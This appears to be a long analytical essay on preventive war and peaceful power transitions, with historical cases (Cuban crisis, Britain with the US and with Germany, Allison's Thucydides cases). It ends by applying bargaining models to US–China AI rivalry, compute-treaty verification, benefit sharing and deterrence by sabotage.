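As with the canal, the result depends on who sets the terms after the shift. If the declining state keeps only a share s of the bargaining surplus, it gets (1 − p − D)(1 − d) + sd in each later period from peace and (1 − p)(1 − d) from fighting now. A patient declining state therefore fights when D(1 − d) > sd. The table gives the smallest shift, in percentage points, that would lead it to fight.

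| Share of the surplus the declining state keeps | War destroys 50% | War destroys 90% | War destroys 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | no shift is large enough | no shift is large enough | no shift is large enough |
| Half | 50 points | no shift is large enough | no shift is large enough |
| One tenth | 10 points | 90 points | no shift is large enough |

If war would destroy nearly everything, a declining state has no reason to start a preventive war unless it would keep almost none of the surplus from avoiding war. This is why mutual deterrence with large, secure nuclear arsenals has been a stronger remedy for the inability to commit to future restraint than the fear of a long conventional war.

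The damage also has to fall on the attacker. A state will expect a much smaller d if it believes it can destroy its rival's weapons in a first strike, or that the fighting will stay limited. The United States and the Soviet Union did fight limited wars, through allies or against each other's allies, in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and millions of people died.

### Near-misses

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came closest to the case the theory describes. The Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and, as Chadefaux notes, its bargaining power would have risen sharply once they were ready to fire. Several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites before then. Kennedy blockaded the island instead, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove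 American missiles from Turkey. Both sides agreed to remove missiles rather than make promises about how they would use them.

The settlement came only after events that neither leader controlled. On 27 October Soviet forces shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba without orders from Moscow. The same day the US Navy, unaware that a Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, dropped small explosive charges to force it to the surface. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

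False alarms from warning systems also came close to causing a war. In November 1979 a training exercise loaded by mistake into an American warning system made it appear that the Soviet Union had launched a large attack. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles.

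Powell's formula does not cover these incidents because it assumes that leaders know what is happening and choose war only if they expect to benefit. Petrov had minutes to decide whether a war had already started. Nuclear weapons made deliberate war irrational, but they also made mistakes far more dangerous because both sides kept missiles ready to launch at short notice.

Forty years of peace cannot show that the risk of accidental nuclear war was small. If it had been 1 percent a year, the two countries would still have had about a two-in-three chance of avoiding such a war for forty years.

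## Which explanation of the peaceful cases holds up

Most of the peaceful transitions involved several remedies at once, so the cases alone do not show which remedy kept the peace. Scholars have argued longest over why Britain and the United States did not fight, and they disagree even about when that transition happened.

### Satisfied challengers and British calculation

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958) and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). The theory describes "a hierarchy of nations" (Tammen, Kugler and Lemke, *Power Transition Theory*), whereas realists start from anarchy. The strongest state has shaped the rules of trade, finance and diplomacy to suit itself and its allies. A rising state that does well under those rules is satisfied and has little reason to overturn them, but a dissatisfied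 one may fight for new rules once it is strong enough. According to Rauch's *Beyond Peace and War*, followers of the theory usually take "strong enough" to mean having 80 percent of the leading state's resources, often measured by GDP.

In this theory the rising state starts the war, whereas in Fearon's account the declining state attacks because it fears what the rising state will do once it is stronger. The two can be combined. If Britain believed the United States was content with a British-run world economy, it had less reason to fear American strength.

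It is hard to tell which states are satisfied before the outcome is known, and Rauch admits that the theory's followers have been "rather unsuccessful" at defining the term. The United States did not sound satisfied in 1895, when Olney claimed it was practically sovereign in the Americas. Over the next eight years Britain gave way on Venezuela, the canal and Alaska, and the American complaints stopped. If British concessions made the United States satisfied, its satisfaction cannot explain why Britain made them. A satisfied state also cannot commit to staying satisfied.

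Near-equality may not be the dangerous moment either. *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict, adds two assumptions to the bargaining model: leaders value certainty, and the losses from a war depend on the balance of power. A strong state can then beat a weak but rising one with few losses and little doubt about the outcome, so the risk of preventive war is highest early in the rise. By this reasoning, Britain should have been most tempted to attack the United States before 1865, when it was still far ahead at sea, rather than around 1900.

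Christopher Layne, a realist, disputed in "Kant or Cant" (1994) that democracies keep peace with each other because they are democracies. He studied four crises in which democracies came close to war, including the *Trent* affair and Venezuela, and concluded that each time one side gave way because of the military balance and the other threats it faced. Britain gave way over Venezuela because it had too many rivals elsewhere to take on another. According to *The Global Power Shift from West to East* in The National Interest, Britain removed the United States as a potential rival by leaving it supreme in the Americas and the Caribbean, then settled its quarrels with France and Russia and lined up with them against Germany.

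The ministers' papers support Layne. Salisbury thought a war with the United States possible and wanted money for it, and Selborne left the American fleet out of his calculations because he could not build against everyone. The explanation also fits the 1920s, when Britain accepted naval equality with the United States even though Germany was beaten, because it expected to lose a building race. But Layne explains why Britain yielded, not why yielding was safe. A state that concedes because it is overstretched remains exposed to the next demand. If he is right, British leaders never solved the commitment problem and accepted the risk because the alternatives looked worse.

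### Friendship, likeness and a postponed transition

The political scientist Charles Kupchan thinks rivals can change how they see each other. In *The accommodation of rising powers in world politics*, Paul quotes the conditions for a peaceful transition that Kupchan set out in 2001. The two states must restrain themselves until they see each other as "benign polities", must agree on the outline of a new international order, and must persuade others that this order is legitimate.

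In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), Kupchan turned this into a sequence, with Britain and the United States as his leading example. A state with too many enemies makes a concession to one of them, which responds with restraint. Contacts between officials, businesses and the public multiply, and eventually people on both sides see the old enemy as a friend. The sequence amounts to a series of costly signals, each small enough that the sender can survive if the other side turns out to be hostile.

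The British concessions of 1895–1906 fit the opening of this sequence, but the United States offered little in return. The Senate rejected a general arbitration treaty in 1897 and rewrote the canal treaty in 1900. As late as 1927 Vansittart thought a war between the two countries possible, so the friendship was either slow to form or easily damaged. Paul doubts that many rivals could meet Kupchan's conditions. He defines accommodation less strictly: the established state grants the rising one the rank of a great power and often accepts its sphere of influence, while the two may go on competing. This definition fairly describes what Britain did in the Americas.

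Schake puts more weight on political character. She argues that at the critical time, "America became an empire and Britain a democracy". The United States took Hawaii and the Philippines while Britain widened its electorate, and the two countries began to see their interests in similar ways. She calls the outcome highly contingent and does not expect it to happen again between the United States and China.

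The similarity between Britain and the United States probably made their quarrels easier to manage, but its timing counts against it as the main cause of peace. Britain passed up several chances to weaken the United States before 1870, when Schake thinks the two countries were only beginning to resemble each other. By the 1920s both were democracies with overseas possessions, yet officials in each worried about war with the other. Similarity also did not stop the United States from withholding atomic information from Britain in 1946 or forcing it out of Suez in 1956.

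Rauch denies that the American rise before 1914 was a peaceful transition. He adds a variable to Organski's theory, the "will to power", which covers how active a state is abroad, whether it has its own plan for international order, and how ready it is to use force for that plan. When a state overtakes the leader without this will, only the balance of measured power changes. Rauch calls the transition "eschewed" if the rising state likes the existing order and "missed" if it dislikes the order but does not act. He places the nineteenth-century United States in one of these groups, and cites Organski and Kugler's observation that Americans kept out of Europe's affairs long after they had the most power. Mitrovich gives a late example in *The Fateful Triangle*. No American representative attended the 1938 Munich meeting where Britain, France, Germany and Italy decided the future of the Czechoslovak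 borderlands, and nobody thought this worth remarking on.

This explains why American power did not threaten Britain in Europe or Asia around 1900. It works less well in the Americas, where by 1901 the United States had fought Spain, taken Puerto Rico and claimed the right to run a canal. It also gives a declining state little reassurance. Rauch warns that a transition a state has avoided or missed may still happen later, and a state without ambition today can no more bind its future leaders than an ambitious one can. The delay mattered because by the time the United States took over, after 1940, Britain was fighting Germany with American supplies and had nothing to gain from resisting.

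Rauch also allows that a leading state can tire of leading, and that the transition may then be peaceful even if the rising state is dissatisfied. In the bargaining model's terms, the declining state no longer values the prize enough to fight for it.

### A forty-point shift over fifty years

The simplest explanation is that power moved too slowly to justify a war. If Britain's chance of winning a war against the United States fell from 70 to 30 percent over fifty years, it fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits in dispute, Powell's threshold for patient states is a drop of about 11 points in a single step, nearly fourteen times as much.

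Krainin's result on slow but persistent shifts shows that this is too reassuring. His condition for preventive war looks at the whole course of a shift, and the war may come only after a delay. Powell's model, extended to many periods, gives the reason. Let the shift take *k* years, and suppose the rising state is as generous as it can be, handing over everything until the shift is complete. After that it will accept no less than it could win by fighting. War follows if what the declining state could win now and what the rising state will insist on later add up to more than there is to share:

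(1 − d)[1 − p + δᵏ(p + D)] > 1.

The symbols are Powell's, but D is now the total shift, and δ is the yearly discount factor. When k is 1, this is Powell's original condition. When the states are so patient that δᵏ is close to 1, the condition is again D(1 − d) > d, but D is the full 40 points instead of the yearly 0.8. Such states would fight if war destroyed less than about 29 percent of the benefits.

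How much a slow shift in power helps therefore depends on how far ahead leaders look. With δ at 0.99, a gain fifty years away is worth about 60 percent of the same gain today, and the British–American shift in the example would cause war if fighting destroyed less than about 11 percent. With δ at 0.95, the distant gain is worth under 8 percent, and the condition for war is not met however little the fighting would destroy.

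The slowness of the shift in power probably did help to keep the peace, because nobody in London could see all of it coming or cared enough about its later stages. Few governments plan fifty years ahead, and even fewer could have predicted the American navy of 1920 from that of 1870. Salisbury, as prime minister, did think on that scale in a 1902 letter regretting that Britain had not intervened forty years earlier, but only in hindsight.

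### Britain and Germany, 1898–1914

The American case is easier to judge when compared with one that ended in war. In ChinaTalk's *Paul Kennedy on Great Powers*, Kennedy points out that Germany and the United States were both cutting into Britain's share of world power at the end of the nineteenth century. Holmes (2014) adds Japan. Of the three, Britain fought only Germany, with American help and Japanese acquiescence.

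Industrial strength does not explain why Britain fought Germany rather than the United States. By Kennedy's figures, the United States made 32 percent of the world's manufactures in 1913, Germany 14.8 percent and Britain 13.6 percent. Naval strength fits the choice better. Germany's warship tonnage rose from about a quarter of Britain's in 1900 to nearly half in 1914, while the American total rose only from 31 to 36 percent of Britain's. The German ships were also based closer to Britain, across the North Sea.

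Britain tried most of the same things with Germany that had worked with the United States. In the spring of 1898 Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, proposed an alliance to the German ambassador. Bernhard von Bülow, the German foreign secretary, put him off because he believed that Britain could never settle with France and Russia and would have to come back with a better offer. Chamberlain tried again in a speech at Leicester in November 1899, calling for an alliance of the German, British and American peoples on grounds of race. When Lansdowne took up the talks in 1901, the Germans wanted Britain to join their alliance with Austria-Hungary and Italy. Salisbury objected that a British government could not promise to fight, because it could not know whether Parliament and the voters would agree when the time came. The talks ended that winter, and Britain allied with Japan instead.

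The colonial deals went little better. In August 1898 Britain and Germany secretly agreed how to divide Portugal's African colonies if Portugal went bankrupt and could not keep them. Portugal did not take the loan on which the scheme depended, and in October 1899 Britain renewed its old promise to defend the Portuguese empire, which Germans resented when they learned of it. Britain and Germany did settle their dispute over Samoa in 1899, redrew the Portuguese scheme in 1913, and initialled an agreement on a German railway to Baghdad in June 1914. Colonial relations were better that summer than they had been for years.

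The naval talks failed over what Britain would promise in return for a limit on the German fleet. Germany's navy law of 1900 provided for 38 battleships, double the number set two years earlier. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain could not fight it without becoming too weak to face its other rivals. In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a limit. The German chancellor wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral if Germany found itself at war. Britain would promise only not to make or join an unprovoked attack. Germany went ahead with another navy law. Churchill, by then head of the Admiralty, proposed a year in which neither side would start new battleships, but no agreement followed.

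Neutrality was the one concession Britain could not safely make to Germany. If Germany had defeated France and Russia, it could have turned all its industry to building ships, and no treaty would have restrained it. This was the commitment problem as Fearon describes it. Britain had no such fear in the Americas, because no American victory over a third country would have put a hostile army across the Channel.

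Even so, Britain did not attack Germany to stop its rise. Sir John Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy destroy the German fleet in harbour, and the King told him he must be mad. Britain entered the war on 4 August 1914, after Germany had invaded Belgium to get at France. German leaders were more afraid of Russia's growth than of Britain's decline. Paul's complaint that transition theories look only at pairs of states applies here. A study of Britain and Germany alone would miss Russia's growth, the power shift that did most to make German leaders ready for war.

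The comparison weakens explanations based on likeness and friendship. The Kaiser was Queen Victoria's grandson. All German men over 25 could vote for their national parliament, while about four in ten British men could not vote for theirs. The German parliament did not choose the chancellor, which was a real difference, but Chamberlain, a British minister who wanted an alliance with Germany, described Germans as kin in his Leicester speech. People seem to have found the resemblances that suited their policy. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* offers a better explanation, predicting that a declining democracy will form defensive alliances against an authoritarian challenger and accommodate a democratic one.

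Power transition theory can easily account for Germany's dissatisfaction, but its proponents must still explain why the war began when Britain was clearly winning the naval race. Rauch (2017), in *A tale of two power transitions*, compares the German and American rises by capability, satisfaction and will to power. By these measures, Germany was nearly the opposite of the United States, with great ambition abroad and only a small lead in industry. The speed of their rises cannot explain the difference, because Germany gained on Britain in manufacturing more slowly than the United States did. Layne's explanation holds up best, because the same reasoning that led Britain to give way to a distant power led it to resist a nearby one.

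In his master's thesis, *Global Power Transitions*, Kreißig (2022) builds a general theory from this geographical point. He argues that an ocean makes invasion difficult and that sea powers care more about trade than conquest, so a transition between two sea powers separated by an ocean should be peaceful. The theory fits the pair it starts from but fits other pairs less well. The Belfer Center case file includes three naval wars that England and the Dutch Republic, both trading powers, fought over trade between 1652 and 1674. Only a narrow sea separated them, so Kreißig could exclude the case. Japan and the United States, however, went to war despite having the Pacific between them. Distance lowers the stakes, but colonies, bases and sea routes can raise them again.

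### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison's project at the Belfer Center, the best-known attempt to count transitions, lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising state threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain, Britain and the United States, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Germany's rise in Europe since 1990. Allison named the pattern "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war inevitable.

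According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the researchers searched standard histories for rivalries between rising and ruling powers, compared them with leading accounts of each case, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle differences. They counted a conflict as a war if fighting killed at least 1,000 people in a year. A widely used dataset lists 95 wars between states since 1816, of which six qualified.

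Critics have attacked both Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases and what people infer from it. Hanania (2021) notes that a naive reader would put the chance of war between the United States and China at 75 percent, and that Allison runs no more sophisticated statistical tests. If the cases were independent, twelve wars would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent, but they are not independent, since the Habsburgs appear in three of the first four. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* objects that only the two world wars and the Cold War approach the scale of a contest between the United States and China. Thucydides may not support Allison's idea either. Misenheimer (2019), in *Thucydides’ Other “Traps”*, finds that his history leaves room for choice and that Allison's metaphor fails as a predictive tool.

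In their main reply, the project's researchers say they sought "the entire universe of cases" and not a sample, so the usual worries about biased sampling do not arise. That holds only if their selection rule finds every case, and there is evidence that it does not. Graduate students and faculty at New York University repeated the exercise with the same question, variables, method and literature, and found 21 cases. They dropped three that they considered dynastic or religious struggles, which left 18. One of the three, England's rise against the Habsburgs and France in the early sixteenth century, was peaceful and is missing from Allison's file.

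Two careful teams using the same rule and the same books thus disagree about a quarter of the list. Missing cases are also likely to be peaceful, because several of the histories that Allison's project searched are histories of war, which give less coverage to rivalries that ended quietly. Even a complete list of past cases would not establish how likely the next one is to end peacefully.

The dates chosen for a case also affect whether it is coded as peaceful. Allison's file places Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century and records no war, but Portugal invaded Castile in 1475 and Spain conquered Portugal in 1580. The NYU case narrative *I. Spain v. Portugal* treats the conquest as a limited dynastic dispute, though another team could reasonably have called it the end of the rivalry.

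The project's researchers also concede that nobody agrees on how to measure national power. Their independent variable is a rapid shift in the balance of power, but they give no rate for it, so the file cannot be used to test whether fast shifts are more dangerous than slow ones. They say they are collecting such measures, and they have invited others to propose more cases, including regional ones.

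Other surveys do not settle the dispute. Lynch and Hoffman reviewed recent studies of transitions since 1500 and found that the vast majority included a war between great powers. In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) found little support for the main claims of power transition theory and concluded that transitions are remarkably rare. The two findings are compatible, because if great powers seldom overtake one another, a count of transitions depends heavily on which near-misses a researcher includes.

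### Remedies in the peaceful and the violent cases

The table below compares the cases in this history by remedy, and adds two cases that ended in war. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in each case.

| Case | Main territorial stakes settled | Arms limited | Alliance or common enemy | Binding institution | War expected to be ruinous | Rising state thought harmless | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
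| Portugal and Spain, 1479–1529 | Yes, with gaps | No | Partly (France) | Weak (papacy) | No | No | Peace |
| Britain and US, 1814–1872 | Yes | On the Great Lakes | No | No | No | Partly | Peace |
| Britain and US, 1895–1906 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Mostly | Peace |
| Britain and US, 1921–1936 | Yes, earlier | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Peace |
| Britain and US, 1940–1958 | Yes, earlier | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, for Britain | Mostly | Peace |
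| West Germany and its neighbours, 1949–1990 | In practice; by treaty in 1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Peace |
| US and Soviet Union, 1945–1991 | Partly | From 1972 | No | No | Yes, from the 1950s | No | Peace |
| Britain and Germany, 1898–1914 | Colonies only | Talks failed | No | No | Partly | No | War |
| US, Britain and Japan, 1921–1941 | No | Until 1936 | No, after 1922 | No | Partly | No | War |

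Settled territory comes closest to separating the peaceful rows from the others. Most of the peaceful rows lack binding institutions, which limits how far Ikenberry's argument about them applies beyond the years after 1945. But four of the seven peaceful rows concern the same two countries, so they are closer to one long case than to four. With nine rows and six remedies, many combinations of remedies would fit equally well.

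The war cases are necessary because a list of peaceful transitions cannot show which remedy kept the peace. If six of seven peaceful transitions followed a border settlement, but so did ten of twelve wars, the settlements would explain little. Britain and Germany had close royal ties and signed an arbitration treaty in 1904 but still went to war in 1914, so a reader who looked only at Iberia and North America might give royal marriages or arbitration too much credit.

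Lee's design is better than most because he tested his own theory and three others on power shifts that included both wars and peaceful cases. Including wars does not remove every difficulty, though. Governments seek arms limits when they are worried, so the limits tend to appear in dangerous rivalries, and a simple comparison could make them look useless or even harmful.

We can also judge a remedy by what happened when it lapsed. The naval treaty limits expired for Britain, the United States and Japan at the same time. Japan began building the largest battleships in the world the following year, but Britain and the United States still did not race each other, so by then something other than the treaties was keeping those two at peace.

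## Bargains that limit or share AI capability

The naval treaties limited how far and how fast power could shift between Britain and the United States. Some researchers expect powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual tasks, to shift power faster than any shipbuilding programme could. They argue that the first state to build it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that the state could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term familiar in *Superintelligence* (2014).

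China is the rising state in its overall rivalry with the United States, but AI could reverse the roles. American companies have led in AI, and if they came close to building powerful AI, China would face a sudden loss of power and have reason to act first. Powell's threshold does not depend on the starting odds, so it applies whether a state is catching up or already leading and pulling further ahead.

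### From a research lead to a decisive advantage

The argument starts with AI systems that can do AI research. Each improvement they make to the software lets the same chips run more of these systems, which then make the next improvement sooner. A lead of a few months could grow until the leader was able to design weapons and defences nobody else could match. It might learn to track every enemy submarine or disable an enemy's command systems. It could then shut down its rivals' AI programmes and make its lead permanent.

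Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so the feedback could also fade. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reduced the question to one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research and the artificial workforce grows in line with efficiency, an r of 1.2 means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 11 percent less time than the last, so progress accelerates. With an r of 0.8, each doubling takes about 19 percent longer. Eth and Davidson thought the evidence favoured a value above 1, at least at first.

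Their case is weaker if research needs chips as much as ideas. Researchers improve AI by running experiments, and thinking faster does not give them more chips for those experiments. If experiments take up a fifth of the time a project needs, even infinitely fast researchers could finish it only five times as fast. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power. One version of their estimate suggested that researchers substitute easily, and another that they hardly substitute at all.

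A lead in software shifts the balance of power only if it also changes the odds of winning a war. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions take a long time to put a new technology to use, however capable it is. An army would still have to build, test and learn to use any weapon that AI designed. Nuclear arsenals make a decisive advantage even harder to gain. China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025, so a first strike that destroyed 99 percent of them would leave six, and the attacker could not rehearse the strike. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *Foreign Affairs* (2025), doubted for similar reasons that AI would end mutual deterrence.

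These objections make a sudden decisive advantage less likely, but they don't rule it out. A government that believed its rival was a year away from such an advantage would have a motive to attack, even if that belief was wrong.

### How far apart the two countries are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimate covers only released models, so it misses any that laboratories in either country have kept private.

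The gap in chips seems to be wider. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying that China's effort to make its own chips is "probably many years behind". He was defending US export controls, so he had reason to stress the gap. Under those controls, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence.

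Seven months is a short lead if the leader must build factories and weapons to benefit from it, because the follower will have similar software before they are ready, but it is a long lead if r is well above 1 and AI can already do most of the research. The two governments can therefore disagree about how much they have to fear from the same gap.

### AI compared with battleships

The table compares the parts of an AI programme with battleships on the features that made the Washington treaty workable.

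| | Battleships in 1922 | AI chips and data centres | Training runs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can rivals count them? | Mostly, from outside | Large sites, yes; small ones, not reliably | Only with access to the chips | No |
| Can states give them up in small amounts? | Yes, about 6% of the American or British limit at a time | Yes, chip by chip | Yes, by capping the computation | No, since every copy is the whole model |
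| Does giving them up cost wealth? | Very little | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| How soon would cheating pay? | After about three years | Months to two years | Days to months | Minutes to hours |

A training run is the computation that produces a model, and the weights are the resulting numbers. A model with a trillion weights can fit on a portable drive, so nobody could prove that every copy was gone. A treaty to destroy weights would therefore depend entirely on trust.

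Of the things that go into AI, chips come closest to battleships, because they are physical objects, only a handful of factories can make the best ones, and a large data centre needs as much electricity as a small city. They are also easier to divide than a fleet. But the same chips that train a military model can serve hospitals and banks, so limiting them would slow economic growth, and Chadefaux identified this as the case where trading away power is hard.

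The sharpest difference is how quickly a country could cheat. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Suppose a treaty let a country keep a million of them for running existing models but not for training new ones. If engineers could make them all work together at a third of their rated speed, they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, far more than GPT-4 needed, in three or four days, leaving a rival less than a week to respond.

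Limiting only training is also difficult. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt problems and learn from their successes, so much of training looks like ordinary use from outside.

### Checking a limit on AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a detailed draft treaty in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the ban would stop frontier development.

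The limit on clusters is low because of the cap. At a third of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about six years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an unregistered cluster would be too slow to be a useful way of breaking the ban. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach that total in three or four days while drawing roughly 14 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use.

Verification would begin with inspectors recording chips as they left the factory and later checking that they were where their owners said. Inspectors would have no such record of chips that left the factory before the treaty, and chips could also be smuggled. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle figure was 140,000, enough for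 fourteen hidden sites of the size just described. China's own chip factories would have to admit inspectors too.

Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot see what it is computing, just as they could count missile silos but not the warheads inside. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training runs, and the inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches and check the results against the fingerprints. A secret run would leave fingerprints that matched nothing in the record.

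The method requires chips that the owner cannot tamper with and inspectors who can repeat the work without stealing it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance, so that if one failed, others might still detect a violation. These included security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for staff who report violations. They found that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the tools did not yet exist or had never been tested against a determined attack. Ben Harack and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluding that states could check many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology.

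Neither approach deals well with better algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years into a treaty, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as a run eight times larger had at the start. After four years, it would match one 64 times larger. The Washington treaty could fix tonnage for a decade because the power of a ton of battleship grew far more slowly. An AI treaty would have to lower its cap repeatedly, and each reduction would need a new agreement. Scher and colleagues would also forbid some research, but that ban would be hard to verify because inspectors cannot count ideas.

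### Arming that everyone can see

Inspection could keep the peace even without treaty limits. In most of the models described earlier, one state grows stronger whatever it decides. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that many large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons. They showed that if the other side can see the investment perfectly, there is no war. A programme big enough to justify a preventive attack would provoke one before it was finished, so the rising state never starts it. A smaller programme goes ahead because stopping it is not worth a war.

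A simple version in Powell's terms shows what happens when detection is uncertain. Let a secret programme raise a state's chance of winning by D, and let its rival detect it in time with probability q. If the rival detects it, the rival attacks at the old odds. The arming state then loses its part of the bargaining surplus, (1 − s)d, where s is the rival's part. Let m be what the programme costs in each period. Patient states will start the programme if

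(1 − q)D(1 − d) > q(1 − s)d + m.

Suppose D is 0.3, d is 0.2, the two sides split the surplus equally, and m is 0.02. The programme is worth starting only if the chance of detection is below about 65 percent. Imperfect inspection can therefore prevent arming, as long as the rival would really attack.

Poor inspection creates a different danger. A state that has found nothing may still suspect a programme, and it gains from attacking if its suspicion b, the probability that the programme exists, satisfies

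bD(1 − d) > sd.

With the same figures, a state would attack if it thought a programme more than about 42 percent likely, so it might attack a country that was not arming. If war would destroy only a twentieth of the benefits, the threshold falls to about 9 percent. Debs and Monteiro's model also implies that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming. Their example is the United States, which invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no nuclear programme.

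An inspection that finds nothing lowers suspicion, though perhaps not enough to prevent war. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival has a secret programme, and inspectors who would catch 80 percent of such programmes report nothing. Its estimate should fall to about 17 percent. That is low enough to prevent a war that would destroy a fifth of the benefits, but preventing one that would destroy only a twentieth would require inspectors who catch about nine programmes in ten. Iraq fits this reading. United Nations inspectors had been back for months and had found no revived nuclear programme, but American leaders expected to win with few losses and invaded.

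The first difficulty in limiting AI is defining what counts as arming. Governments can recognise a bomb programme, but a company that trains a better model for its customers may create a military advantage without anyone intending to. Its government might not understand what the company had built until after a rival state did. Inspectors would also have to detect arming before it produced an advantage, so they would need to examine research plans and early experiments as well as finished systems.

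Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring close enough to catch cheating often reveals enough to help an attacker. An inspector who visits every data centre learns where to strike, and one who can examine a model may learn how to copy it. Battleships raised little of this problem, because states willingly displayed them in harbour.

Peace in this model is also harsh on the state that would otherwise have grown, which stays weaker for fear of attack and gets nothing in return. That state has a lasting reason to hide its work, so sharing the gains might make it more willing to accept inspection.

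### Sharing the gains

Guaranteeing each side a share of what AI produces could work like a territorial settlement, since a state that already has half can win only the other half.

States may also prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. Suppose a government values wealth by its square root, so that each extra unit matters less. It would then value an even chance of winning everything the same as a guaranteed quarter. If two such governments had equal chances of winning a contest, both would prefer any split that gave each more than a quarter, even if the contest destroyed nothing. This preference could be strong if AI made both countries very rich. But the argument applies to wealth, not to military rank, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and a high income will not satisfy a government that fears for its survival.

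*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources used to build AI, access to the systems, and the money they earn. Sharing money does the least to change the military balance, which makes it the safest thing for a leading state to offer but also means it gives the weaker state little protection. Handing over the weights of an advanced model would protect the weaker state better, but it would transfer the whole capability at once, and the leading state could not take it back.

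Any share that arrives later is a promise by the stronger state. Stock in foreign companies gives the holder a legal right to income, but the company's government can block it. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. They had strong reasons, but the freeze showed other governments that they could lose access to their foreign assets in a crisis.

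Access to computing power has the same weakness. Chinese organisations had been renting computing power in overseas data centres. On 16 November 2026 the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent also noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China builds up its own chip industry. A state that expects its rival to cut it off has reason to pay more for a supply it controls.

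Data centres on the weaker state's soil would be a more secure share, since the leader would have to use force to take them back. They would also help that state train its own models. A jointly owned laboratory could go further, with both governments on its board and staff from both countries in every team. Like the High Authority over European coal and steel, it would let each side watch the other's work without stopping it. It would bind them only if neither country could do as well by leaving, and that can change quickly once one partner has learned what it needs, as it did under the Quebec Agreement. Baruch's plan to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority failed before the authority was created.

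As at Tordesillas, a deal is easier to reach early. A government has little reason to share if it expects to win the AI race, and little to offer once it knows it has lost. The seven-month gap may leave both sides uncertain enough to prefer a guaranteed share, unless their leaders are confident of winning.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that, even without a treaty, states could be deterred from seeking dominance in AI. It argues that a state close to dominance would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of its AI systems or lost it, so rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. Because every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already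 describes the position of the leading AI powers.

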